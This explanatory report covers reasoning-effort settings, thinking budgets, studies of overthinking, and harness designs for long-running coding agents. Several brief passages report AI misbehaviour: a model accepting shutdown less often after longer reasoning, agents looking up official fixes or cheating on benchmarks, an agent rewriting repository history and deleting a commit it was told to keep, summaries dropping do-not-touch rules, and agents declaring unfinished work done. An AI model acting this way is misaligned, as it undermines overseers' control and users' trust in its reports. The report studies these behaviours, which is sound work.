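Verma recommends a token cap or a forced end to the thinking when reasoning needs a firm limit. The forced end is usually better because it can leave room for an answer, as the Qwen team's cutoff for Qwen3 does. Customers of the newest commercial models generally can't force this end, because the hard limit covers the thinking and the answer together. OpenAI warns that a response can reach the limit before any visible text appears, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. It recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first try its models.

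### Anthropic's move to adaptive thinking

Anthropic has gradually replaced fixed thinking budgets with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and how much. Anthropic lists what each model accepts:

| Claude models | Fixed thinking budget | Thinking by default | Can the user turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | The only thinking mode | Off | Yes |
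| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Works, but deprecated | Off | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Rejected | Off | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | Rejected | Adaptive | Yes |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | Adaptive | Only at high effort or below |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Rejected | Adaptive | Only up-front thinking, at high effort or below |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5 to 5.2, Mythos 5 to 5.2 | Rejected | Adaptive | No |

On models from 4.7 onward, a request with a fixed budget returns an error with instructions to use adaptive thinking and an effort level instead. The exception is Claude Mythos Preview, which accepts a fixed budget but doesn't let users turn thinking off.

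Claude thinks on every request when it has a fixed budget, but with adaptive thinking it can skip thinking on easy ones, especially at lower effort levels. In an agent's loop, Claude typically does most of its reasoning in the first request after a new user message. It can skip thinking on later requests that only process tool results, even at max effort, and it tends to think less per request as the conversation gets longer. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking* said that Claude "always thinks" at max effort, but the current version says that no effort level guarantees thinking.

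AWS's *Adaptive thinking* claims that the new arrangement "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed budget, but AWS sells access to Claude, so this isn't independent evidence. A model may plausibly judge how much thinking it needs better than a developer who picks one number for every request, but in the open models above, thinking length matched difficulty only loosely. Anthropic also concedes that fixed budgets are useful when a developer needs predictable delays or precise control over thinking costs. Customers lose some of that control when they move to the newer models.

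The change makes "hybrid" a less useful label. Claude Opus 5.5 still fits the definition, because the same weights can answer a simple question directly and think before answering a hard one. But in 2025, the main attraction of a hybrid was that the customer could choose the mode.

Turning thinking off has side effects on some models that still allow it. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* reports that Claude Opus 5 sometimes writes a tool call into its visible text when thinking is off. The call never runs, and the text stays in the history, where it affects later turns. Internal formatting tags can also appear in the reply, and instructions not to think make this problem worse. Anthropic's main advice is to turn thinking back on and lower the effort level to save tokens.

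### Controls from OpenAI, Google and open models

OpenAI also uses effort levels, which range from none to max, but the available levels vary by model. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 did not support "none", and GPT-5.1 made it the default. OpenAI has since removed the option from its strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not support it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the models that still do.

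OpenAI offers a second setting, called reasoning mode, for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. In "pro" mode, the model does more work on each answer, and OpenAI charges for the extra tokens. Customers choose the mode and the effort level separately, so a request can combine pro mode with medium effort. As with Claude, the effort level guides the model without fixing a token count, and the model uses fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

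Google has also moved from token budgets to levels. Developers can give Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of up to 24,576 thinking tokens. Setting it to 0 turns thinking off, and −1 lets the model set the amount. Gemini 3 models take a thinking level instead, and Google Cloud says the default is high for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Customers can't turn thinking off on at least some Gemini 3 models.

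Effort level names have no common scale across developers, so software that translates between their settings can change the level a customer gets. For example, Vercel's gateway, which passes requests to models from many developers, has a shared effort setting. On Gemini 3 models, this setting translates "low" to low and other levels to high, so a customer who asks for medium effort gets high.

Open-weight models usually put the switch for thinking in the prompt, where anyone running the model can change it. Qwen3's empty thinking section is one example. Google's Gemma 4 thinks when the system prompt (the standing instructions) begins with a special marker, and removing the marker is meant to turn thinking off. That doesn't always help people who use the model through someone else's service. In *Disable thinking for Gemma 4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user named letanloc complained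 of waiting more than 60 seconds for an answer to a simple question. Another user reported the same problem and wasn't sure the documented method worked.

### When Claude Code's settings changed

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product, two of which affected thinking. The models' weights and the API had not changed, so the episode is a rough natural experiment on what the settings do.

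The first change was to the default effort level. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with a default of high. For some users, it occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In its internal tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

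The second change removed old thinking from the conversation history. Claude Code normally keeps this thinking so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. From 26 March, Anthropic meant to clear it once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, a bug cleared it again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If a user sent a follow-up message in the middle of a tool call, reasoning from the job in progress could also be removed.

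Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The missing thinking also changed the prompt each time, so the provider couldn't reuse its stored computation. Anthropic believes this explains why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

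The third change limited visible text. On 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, at most 100 in its final reply. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. But in broader evaluations later, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Scores may have dropped because the model also reasons in the text between tool calls, much as Qwen3-8B learned to reason in its visible answer when thinking was off. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

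In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) accepted that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not to blame. The evidence is enough to show that settings around an unchanged model can noticeably affect its work, but it is much weaker on the size of each effect. The first two changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and Anthropic published no score for either. User complaints are also a poor measure of quality, and Anthropic at first found them hard to tell apart from ordinary variation in feedback.

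The lower default mattered because most users never changed it, even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. After the reversal, Claude Code's default became xhigh for Opus 4.7 and high for every other model. Anthropic has since returned to a medium default for direct requests to Opus 5.5, one level below Opus 5's default. Effort levels are calibrated separately for each model, so the lower level doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5.5 thinks less.

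## When does more thinking help, and when does it hurt?

More thinking usually raises accuracy up to some length, after which accuracy levels off and in some experiments falls. That length is often around 10,000 tokens for a single answer from an open model, but agents working on coding and security tasks can still gain from millions of tokens.

### What each doubling buys

As a formula, the logarithmic rise that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics is:

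A = a + b log₂(T)

A is accuracy, T is the number of thinking tokens, b is the gain from each doubling, and a sets the height of the line. Suppose b is 5 points and a model scores 60% with 1,000 tokens. It then scores 65% with 2,000, 70% with 4,000 and 75% with 8,000. The first 5-point gain takes 1,000 extra tokens, the second takes 2,000, and the third takes 4,000. The formula can only hold over a limited range, because accuracy can't pass 100%.

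We can test the formula with scores from Skywork-R1V3, an open 38-billion-parameter model that reasons about images. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) lists its accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, under five limits on output length. The last column of the table gives the values on a logarithmic line drawn through the first two scores.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Gain from doubling | Logarithmic prediction |
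|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.6% | – | 61.6% |
| 2,000 | 67.7% | 6.1 | 67.7% |
| 4,000 | 72.3% | 4.6 | 73.8% |
| 8,000 | 75.2% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| 16,000 | 76.0% | 0.8 | 86.0% |

This model's gains shrink with each doubling of tokens. Even a logarithmic curve, in which each equal gain takes twice as many tokens as the last, predicts a result ten points too high at 16,000 tokens.

The model usually stayed far below the higher limits in the table, and its average response with thinking on was 1,272 tokens. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens therefore doesn't increase token use on most questions, and the extra 0.8 points come from the few that need more than 8,000.

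When a longer chain of thought stops helping, a developer can use the tokens to generate more chains instead. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA using compute equivalent to 256 independent samples per question, with up to 64,000 thinking tokens per sample and a learned scoring model to choose among them. That allowed up to about 16.4 million tokens per question, which would cost $246 at the model's price, though most samples probably used far fewer tokens than the limit. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 84.6% on GPQA Diamond with a single attempt at medium effort.

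### Why a tight budget can be worse than none

With thinking off, Skywork-R1V3 scored 68.9% on MMMU and wrote 263 tokens on average. That score is higher than with thinking limited to 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. By interpolation from the table, thinking would match it at a limit of roughly 2,400 tokens.

The likely reason is the same as for the capped Qwen3-8B: some responses never reach an answer. If F is the share of responses that finish, p is the accuracy of those that finish and q is the accuracy of those that don't, then:

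A = F × p + (1 − F) × q

If p is 76%, the model's accuracy with plenty of room, and q is zero, thinking beats the 68.9% scored without it only when more than 91% of responses finish. Cutting off one response in ten would therefore cancel the whole benefit. The real numbers will differ, because easy questions tend to finish first and an unfinished response can still contain a lucky guess. But thinking added only seven points on this benchmark, so losing a small share of answers can still cancel the gain.

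Another test by the Skywork team supports this explanation. They blocked words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which discouraged the model from starting new lines of thought but let it finish. It averaged 1,040 tokens and scored 74.1%, a loss of two points, compared with a loss of fourteen when it was cut off at about a thousand tokens.

The early part of the Skywork curve may therefore be steep largely because fewer responses are being interrupted. Such a curve doesn't show that each question needs 8,000 tokens of thought.

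### Right answers that turn wrong

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, looked for the point at which extra thinking does harm. They used budget forcing to make two open 32B models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek's R1, think for set lengths between 500 and 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, the R1 model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. The s1 model's accuracy fell from 47.6% at 12,000 tokens to 45.8% at 16,000.

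They also tracked each change of answer from one budget to the next. From 7,000 tokens onward, R1 changed a right answer to a wrong one 60 times and a wrong answer to a right one 55 times. From 12,000 onward, the counts were 79 and 24. In one combinatorics problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000, it had changed the answer to 198 after reasoning that it might have overcounted.

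These counts conflict with the reported accuracy and with each other. A net loss of 55 right answers after 12,000 tokens can't be reconciled with a drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems, which is about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues also describe each count as covering every later change up to 16,000 tokens, so the count from 1,000 tokens should be the largest, yet it includes only 31 changes from right to wrong. They also describe one deterministic answer per problem, which means accuracy could change only in steps of 1.7 points. Either the paper leaves out part of the procedure or some of the numbers are wrong. The levelling-off after 8,000 tokens is consistent with other work on models of this size, but the crossover at 7,000 needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

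Their tests on MATH-500 suggest that the point where more thinking starts to hurt depends on how hard the problem is. Accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens of thinking on the easiest problems and at about 7,500 on the hardest.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

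| Task | What the model has to do | What happened with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with distractors | Count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant statistics or code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with statistics, and to about 80% with code |
| Predicting grades | Estimate a student's grade from habits such as study time and sleep | Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study time, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress |
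| Zebra puzzles | Work out who has what from a list of interlocking clues | Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were all less accurate in their longer attempts |

The failures differed by model. On the counting task with code, o3 improved when it thought for longer, but it had more trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One such question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often tried to solve the birthday paradox instead.

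When the prompt included several students with their real grades, most of the trouble with grades went away, and the models kept relying on study time however long they thought. A model that has only its own guesses can reach a plausible but weak theory, and a few real cases seem to prevent that.

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. They designed their tasks as traps, so the results show that longer thinking can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use. They also asked models whether they would accept being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would in 60% of responses with little reasoning and 47% with the most, while o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%. On most of the other safety questions, reasoning length made little consistent difference.

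### Forced thinking and chosen thinking

Much of the evidence for overthinking comes from models that researchers forced to keep reasoning after they would have stopped. This probably exaggerates the harm. In training, the word "Wait" usually came before a correction, so adding it after a model has finished reasoning may prompt the model to look for a mistake even if there isn't one. Forced continuation can also produce repetition. Zhou and colleagues read 80 of the cases where an answer changed from right to wrong and attributed 12.5% to degenerated text.

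They argue that forcing R1 to think longer is not the main cause of its lower accuracy. When R1 chose to write between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, it was right 47.3% of the time, close to the 48.2% for forced thinking of the same length. But a model left to itself writes more on harder problems, so its long attempts would be less accurate even if the extra thinking helped. This comparison can't separate the effect of longer thinking from that of harder problems.

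Gema and colleagues dealt with that problem better. They gave models each question five times without mentioning length, then sorted the five attempts from shortest to longest, so every length group contained the same questions. On the counting task with five distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest. It did not fall this way when the researchers requested particular lengths. On the zebra puzzles too, the decline was stronger and more consistent when models chose their own length.

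Even so, an attempt may run long because it went wrong early. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. When an early mistake causes the extra length, stopping the model sooner would only produce a wrong answer faster.

Nogueira and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the answer at regular points in the same naturally written chain, which lets them compare different lengths of it. On the 2025 AIME, most of the correct answers from Phi 4, a Microsoft model, appeared before 10,000 tokens, while a 70B distilled DeepSeek model levelled off at about 20,000. They also tried a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero if the model isn't certain enough to answer. Under that rule, the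 14B DeepSeek model's average score on the 30 problems peaked at 6.9 after 11,000 tokens and fell to −0.8 by 31,000. The later thinking mostly turned "don't know" into a confident wrong answer, a change that doesn't affect ordinary accuracy because both count as failures.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Entertain, then Cancel* that the effect of thinking on how models interpret language reversed as natural chains of thought grew longer. Most people who hear "some boys play" infer that not all of them do. Qwen3-8B made this inference 37.2 percentage points more often when it stopped after 128 thinking tokens than with no thinking. After 1,024 tokens, it made the inference 21.8 points less often than with no thinking, because it had started to check what the words strictly entail. Natural thinking made readings of "some" or "or" more literal in 30 of 40 open models, but less literal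 in some others, including DeepSeek's V4 models.

Whether moving to the literal reading counts as harm depends on the task, since that reading is right in a logic exam but often wrong in conversation. The same thinking improved Qwen3-8B's score on figurative language by 10.7 points. Still, these models kept thinking without being forced to, and they moved away from an interpretation they had reached early on.

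Forcing a model to think longer probably adds some errors, but it doesn't explain the whole effect, because models sometimes reason their way out of good answers without being forced. The evidence is strongest on questions with a tempting distraction or two defensible readings, and much weaker on ordinary mathematics.

### Coding agents at different effort levels

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at every effort level they could afford, on mathematics, science questions and two agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and their sample from SWE-Bench Pro has 44 tasks that involve changing real software projects. The table shows selected scores, in percent. "Top" means xhigh for OpenAI's models and max for the others.

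| Model and benchmark | No thinking | Low | Medium | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Inkling, Terminal-Bench | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Bench Pro | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
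| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-Bench Pro | 40.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, SWE-Bench Pro | 56.8 | 54.5 | – | 61.4 | 72.7 |

Raising Sol's effort above low could add almost nothing to its AIME score. On the agent tasks, Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models to run, kept improving up to its highest tested level, while Sol levelled off at high effort. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, scored higher on Terminal-Bench without thinking than at any thinking level. Each agent score comes from one run per task, so the margins of error are wide. Sol's score of 85.4% has a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 91%, and its apparent drop at the top level could easily be chance.

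The SWE-Bench Pro figures above come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In the original, agents could sometimes find the official fix in the project's history. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, it scored 59.1% at both levels. Much of the original 16-point gain had therefore probably come from finding the answer. This is a reason to distrust any chart of coding scores by effort level if the benchmark lets agents find the solutions.

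Higher effort also cost more on tasks that didn't need it. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every level, its average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and the number of model calls nearly doubled. Turning thinking off didn't reliably save money. On tasks that Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls without thinking and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without thinking cost 4.6 times as much. Without thinking, Luna seems to have used trial and error instead of planning.

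At xhigh effort, Sol solved five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved at high. In a separate test with four runs per task, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce them, so they don't prove that extra effort made those tasks harder. A few individual cases do look like overthinking. In a task to remove sensitive material from a code repository, GLM-5.2's lower-effort run passed. Its max-effort run did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the task required it to keep.

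Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort level and moving to the highest only if the result fails a check. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% at fixed top effort to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. For four of the eight models, however, this approach cost more than fixed top effort. The comparison also favours the method because it allows a second attempt at every failed task and uses the benchmark's own grader to identify failures. A developer with a good test suite can approximate that grader, but many jobs have no such check.

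Average scores can hide gains in reliability. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 got a perfect score on the first try in 5 of 18 coding runs at high effort and 16 of 18 at xhigh. The average score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42. Most of the failures at high effort were in installing packages or starting the finished program, which a user would notice at once. The study is small and observational, but it suggests that more thinking may improve reliability even where the scores in the table are flat.

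A flat score can also mean that the test is too easy. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes two tasks on which Claude Opus 5 scored the same at all five effort levels, although the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest on one of them. The model already had full marks at the default level. Its score on one task was initially recorded as 29 out of 31, but the researchers traced both missing points to faults in their own checker.

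Extra effort did little to stop GPT-5.4 mini from changing code that didn't need fixing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested the model on requests to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at extra high effort, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, apparently because the model needed to be told that doing nothing was acceptable.

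### Token budgets for whole runs

A token budget for a whole run determines how long an agent can keep trying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, or roughly 7% per doubling if the gain is spread evenly.

On AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also found that newer models kept gaining at large budgets, while older ones gained less. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, models need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer.

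These budgets are about a thousand times larger than the lengths at which the open models above levelled off on mathematics. This is partly because a model thinking alone can only rework what it already has, while an agent gets new information from every command it runs. A failed test or an error message can rule out an idea that more thinking would not have. The totals also include text that the agent reads, so they aren't comparable with thinking tokens.

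AISI's curves are also limited because they plot cumulative success, meaning the share of attempts that have succeeded by a given budget. These curves can't fall, so they wouldn't show an agent reaching a working solution and then spoiling it.

Evaluation rules can produce the opposite error. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent plateau may come from a limit on turns or time. Terminal-Bench stops an agent after a set time, and Sun and colleagues counted a SWE-Bench Pro run as a failure if it cost more than $5, even when the code passed. Agents at higher effort take longer and spend more, so they are more likely to hit these limits. That may explain some of the flattening in scores at the top effort levels.

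When AISI measures time horizons, it caps runs at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models, and it states that the cap understates what they can do. In a separate cybersecurity experiment with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, it judged that performance would probably still improve with a larger budget, especially for recent models.

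## How does a coding agent keep working for hours or days?

A coding agent can keep working after its context window fills up because most of its work is on disk, not in the conversation. The harness gives the model a summary or starts a new session, and the model continues from the code, the tests and any notes it has left. The code nearly always survives this, but instructions and the reasons for earlier decisions are often lost.

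### One feature across several context windows

Suppose a user asks an agent to add shared lists to a to-do app and tells it not to touch the login code. The job takes six hours and fills several context windows.

The agent reads the code and makes a plan. It considers storing permissions inside each list, rejects that because finding all of one person's lists would be slow, and chooses a separate table. The plan exists only in the context window until the agent writes it to a file, with a list of tasks such as checking permissions on the server and building the invitation screen. The file will remain whatever happens to the conversation, but it probably doesn't include the rejected idea, so a later session may waste time trying it again.

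Next, the agent edits the code. Its edits stay on disk even if they're unfinished. If the context window fills up while the agent is writing the permission checks, the next session may start with code that doesn't run and no explanation of why.

The agent also writes tests, runs them and reads the output. The test files remain, but some harnesses delete old output from the history to save space. This usually does little harm because the agent can run the tests again. It matters more when a result is hard to reproduce, such as a single failure in a test that later passed.

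When the tests pass, the agent saves its work with Git, a version-control program. If a later edit breaks something, the agent can return to any saved version, called a commit. Git doesn't record what the agent tried and abandoned between commits.

By now the history is close to the limit. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that most coding harnesses compact at around 90–95% of the context window. The model might write in its summary that the server side works and the invitation screen is half built, but leave out the rule about the login code, which isn't written down anywhere else.

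Compaction can also remove the model's earlier thinking. Some models and harnesses keep that thinking in context until compaction, while others drop it sooner. Claude Code keeps it, which makes the input longer at every step (Liu and Han, 2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?*). Salle and colleagues tested what happens when the harness deletes old thinking just before the model writes its summary. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse. The test had only two runs on each of three papers, so the drop could partly be chance. Still, it fits what happened in spring 2026, when a bug removed Claude Code's earlier thinking and users noticed it forgetting things and repeating itself.

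The harness can also end the session and start a new one instead of compacting. The agent then has no memory of the job, so it reads the plan, the notes and the Git log, runs the tests and finds that the invitation screen comes next. If the notes quote the user's rule about the login code, the agent can read it in each new session.

A crash can destroy the record of a session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of its hosted agent service that kept the harness, the session and the working files in one container, an isolated environment for running software. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic moved the session log outside the container, so a new harness can read it and continue from the last recorded event. The model can also use the log to look up details that compaction removed from its context.

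### What compaction loses

For current models, the number of compactions seems to matter little to whether a coding job succeeds. Salle and colleagues kept the harness fixed and changed the point at which it compacted. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lower threshold, and no model averaged more than two at the higher one. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 or more.

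*You don't need long context* (2026) reports a similar result on six benchmarks. On long tasks, leading closed models did about as well with a short context window, which forced them to compact often, as with a long one.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It took successful agent runs, had a model compact the history partway through, and let the original agent finish the task from the compacted history. Agents completed 68.5% of the tasks when Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models tested, did the compacting. The average was 56.7%. Starting only from successful runs may exaggerate the loss, because agents would probably have failed some of these tasks on a second attempt even with the full history.

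The kind of task probably matters too. A coding agent can recover a lot by rereading its files, but an agent searching for information may have its findings only in the conversation. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a case from a web-search benchmark in which a summary made in the middle of reasoning erased four facts the agent had already verified, so it had to guess.

Rules are easier to lose than code when an agent's context is summarized. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The rules forbid the agent to copy the original, use the internet, or submit a version derived from the original. The harness's instructions explicitly called for lasting constraints in each summary, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the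 tenth omitted an average of 1.93.

GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Once a summary omits a rule, the next summary has nothing to restore it from. Even if each compaction had a 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten compactions.

The same researchers also looked at 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The login rule in the to-do example belongs to the last group. A benchmark that checks only whether the new feature works wouldn't detect the loss of that rule. But the experiments found no sign that forgetting the rules caused the cheating, since the agents that cheated on ProgramBench had started cheating before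 the first compaction.

Several methods try to make compaction less damaging:

- *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a model to compact when it finishes a stage of the work, before it reaches the limit. The original task stays in the context unchanged.
- *CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids making summaries of summaries. It preserves as much as it can of the latest stretch of work word for word and keeps only traces of older work.
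- Salle and colleagues had the harness save the full history to a file and tell the model where it was. Scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

The last result suggests that stored information helps only if the model looks it up at the right time. A few important rules are probably safer in a short file that the harness adds to every new context.

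### Compaction, fresh sessions and simple loops

The simplest design is a single agent that compacts its context whenever it needs to. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows this way. Codex compacts the session automatically each time it nears the limit, until the task is finished. OpenAI says the model has worked for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations, but the announcement doesn't include a success rate for runs of that length.

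Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a different design that relies on fresh sessions. Anthropic compares the problem to a software project staffed by engineers in shifts, where each new engineer remembers nothing of the previous shift. An initialising agent runs once to prepare the project for later agents. According to a talk on the method published by AI Engineer (2026), this agent creates a Git repository, a setup script, a progress file and a list of features, each marked as passing or failing.

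Each later session reads the notes and the Git log, builds one feature, tests it, commits the code and marks the feature as passing. Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post, mentions a list of more than 200 features. It says the design addresses two failures, in which agents either tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, or saw a partly built project and declared it finished.

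A harness feature that helps one model can be useless for the next. Anthropic added context resets to its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context limit approached. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were no longer useful.

The Ralph loop also uses fresh sessions, but with almost no machinery. Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, published it in July 2025. *Loop Engineering* (2026) quotes its simplest form:

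`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

This line runs Claude Code in an endless loop, restarting it with the same instructions each time it finishes. The agent's progress is in the project's files. For the to-do app, `PROMPT.md` could tell the agent to do the next unfinished task and leave the login code alone, and every session would start with those instructions. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working agent of this kind in an evening, but that making it recoverable and secure takes much more work.

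There is little good evidence on which design works best. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared four on long programming tasks. Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which split a job among several workers, solved 24.1% of tasks. Goal modes, which keep an agent working toward a stated objective, solved 20.6% in Codex and 17.7% in Claude Code. The Ralph loop solved 7.8%. The benchmark has 112 tasks, but three of these percentages don't match a whole number of tasks out of 112. The designs were therefore probably not tested on the same set, and the ranking may be weak evidence of which design is better.

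### How Cursor coordinated many agents

Using many agents at once can speed up a large project, but the agents have to share the work. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, describes several attempts at this in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*.

Cursor first gave all the agents equal status. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock allowed only one agent to claim a task at a time. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three.

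Cursor then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file, but an agent's change failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for building a whole feature, so the project could go on for a long time without real progress.

Cursor got better results by giving agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers each took one task, finished it and submitted the code without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether the project should continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Cursor also tried an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but dropped the role because it slowed the work more than it helped,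 and workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

In the to-do example, a planner might give the server checks to one worker and the invitation screen to another. Neither would need to see the other's conversation, but both would need the same description of how the server reports a refused request. If the planner leaves that out, both workers can finish their tasks and still produce parts that don't work together.

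With this arrangement, hundreds of workers could contribute to one project at once, and Cursor tested it by having agents work on a web browser for nearly a week. But Lin's account comes from the company that built the system and includes no controlled comparison. Cursor changed the prompts and models as well as the roles, and Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than either the harness or the models. The case against the lock is stronger, because the waiting is easy to observe and has an obvious cause.

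### Who decides that the job is finished

In the simplest harness, the model decides, because any message without a tool call ends the turn, even if the job isn't done.

Models often stop too early, so some harnesses prompt them to continue. In the PaperBench tests, whenever a model wrote a message without a tool call, the harness sent a message instructing it to take the next step and saying that it had plenty of time left. This keeps the agent working but doesn't detect when the job is finished, so the run can continue until the time limit, which was ten hours in these tests.

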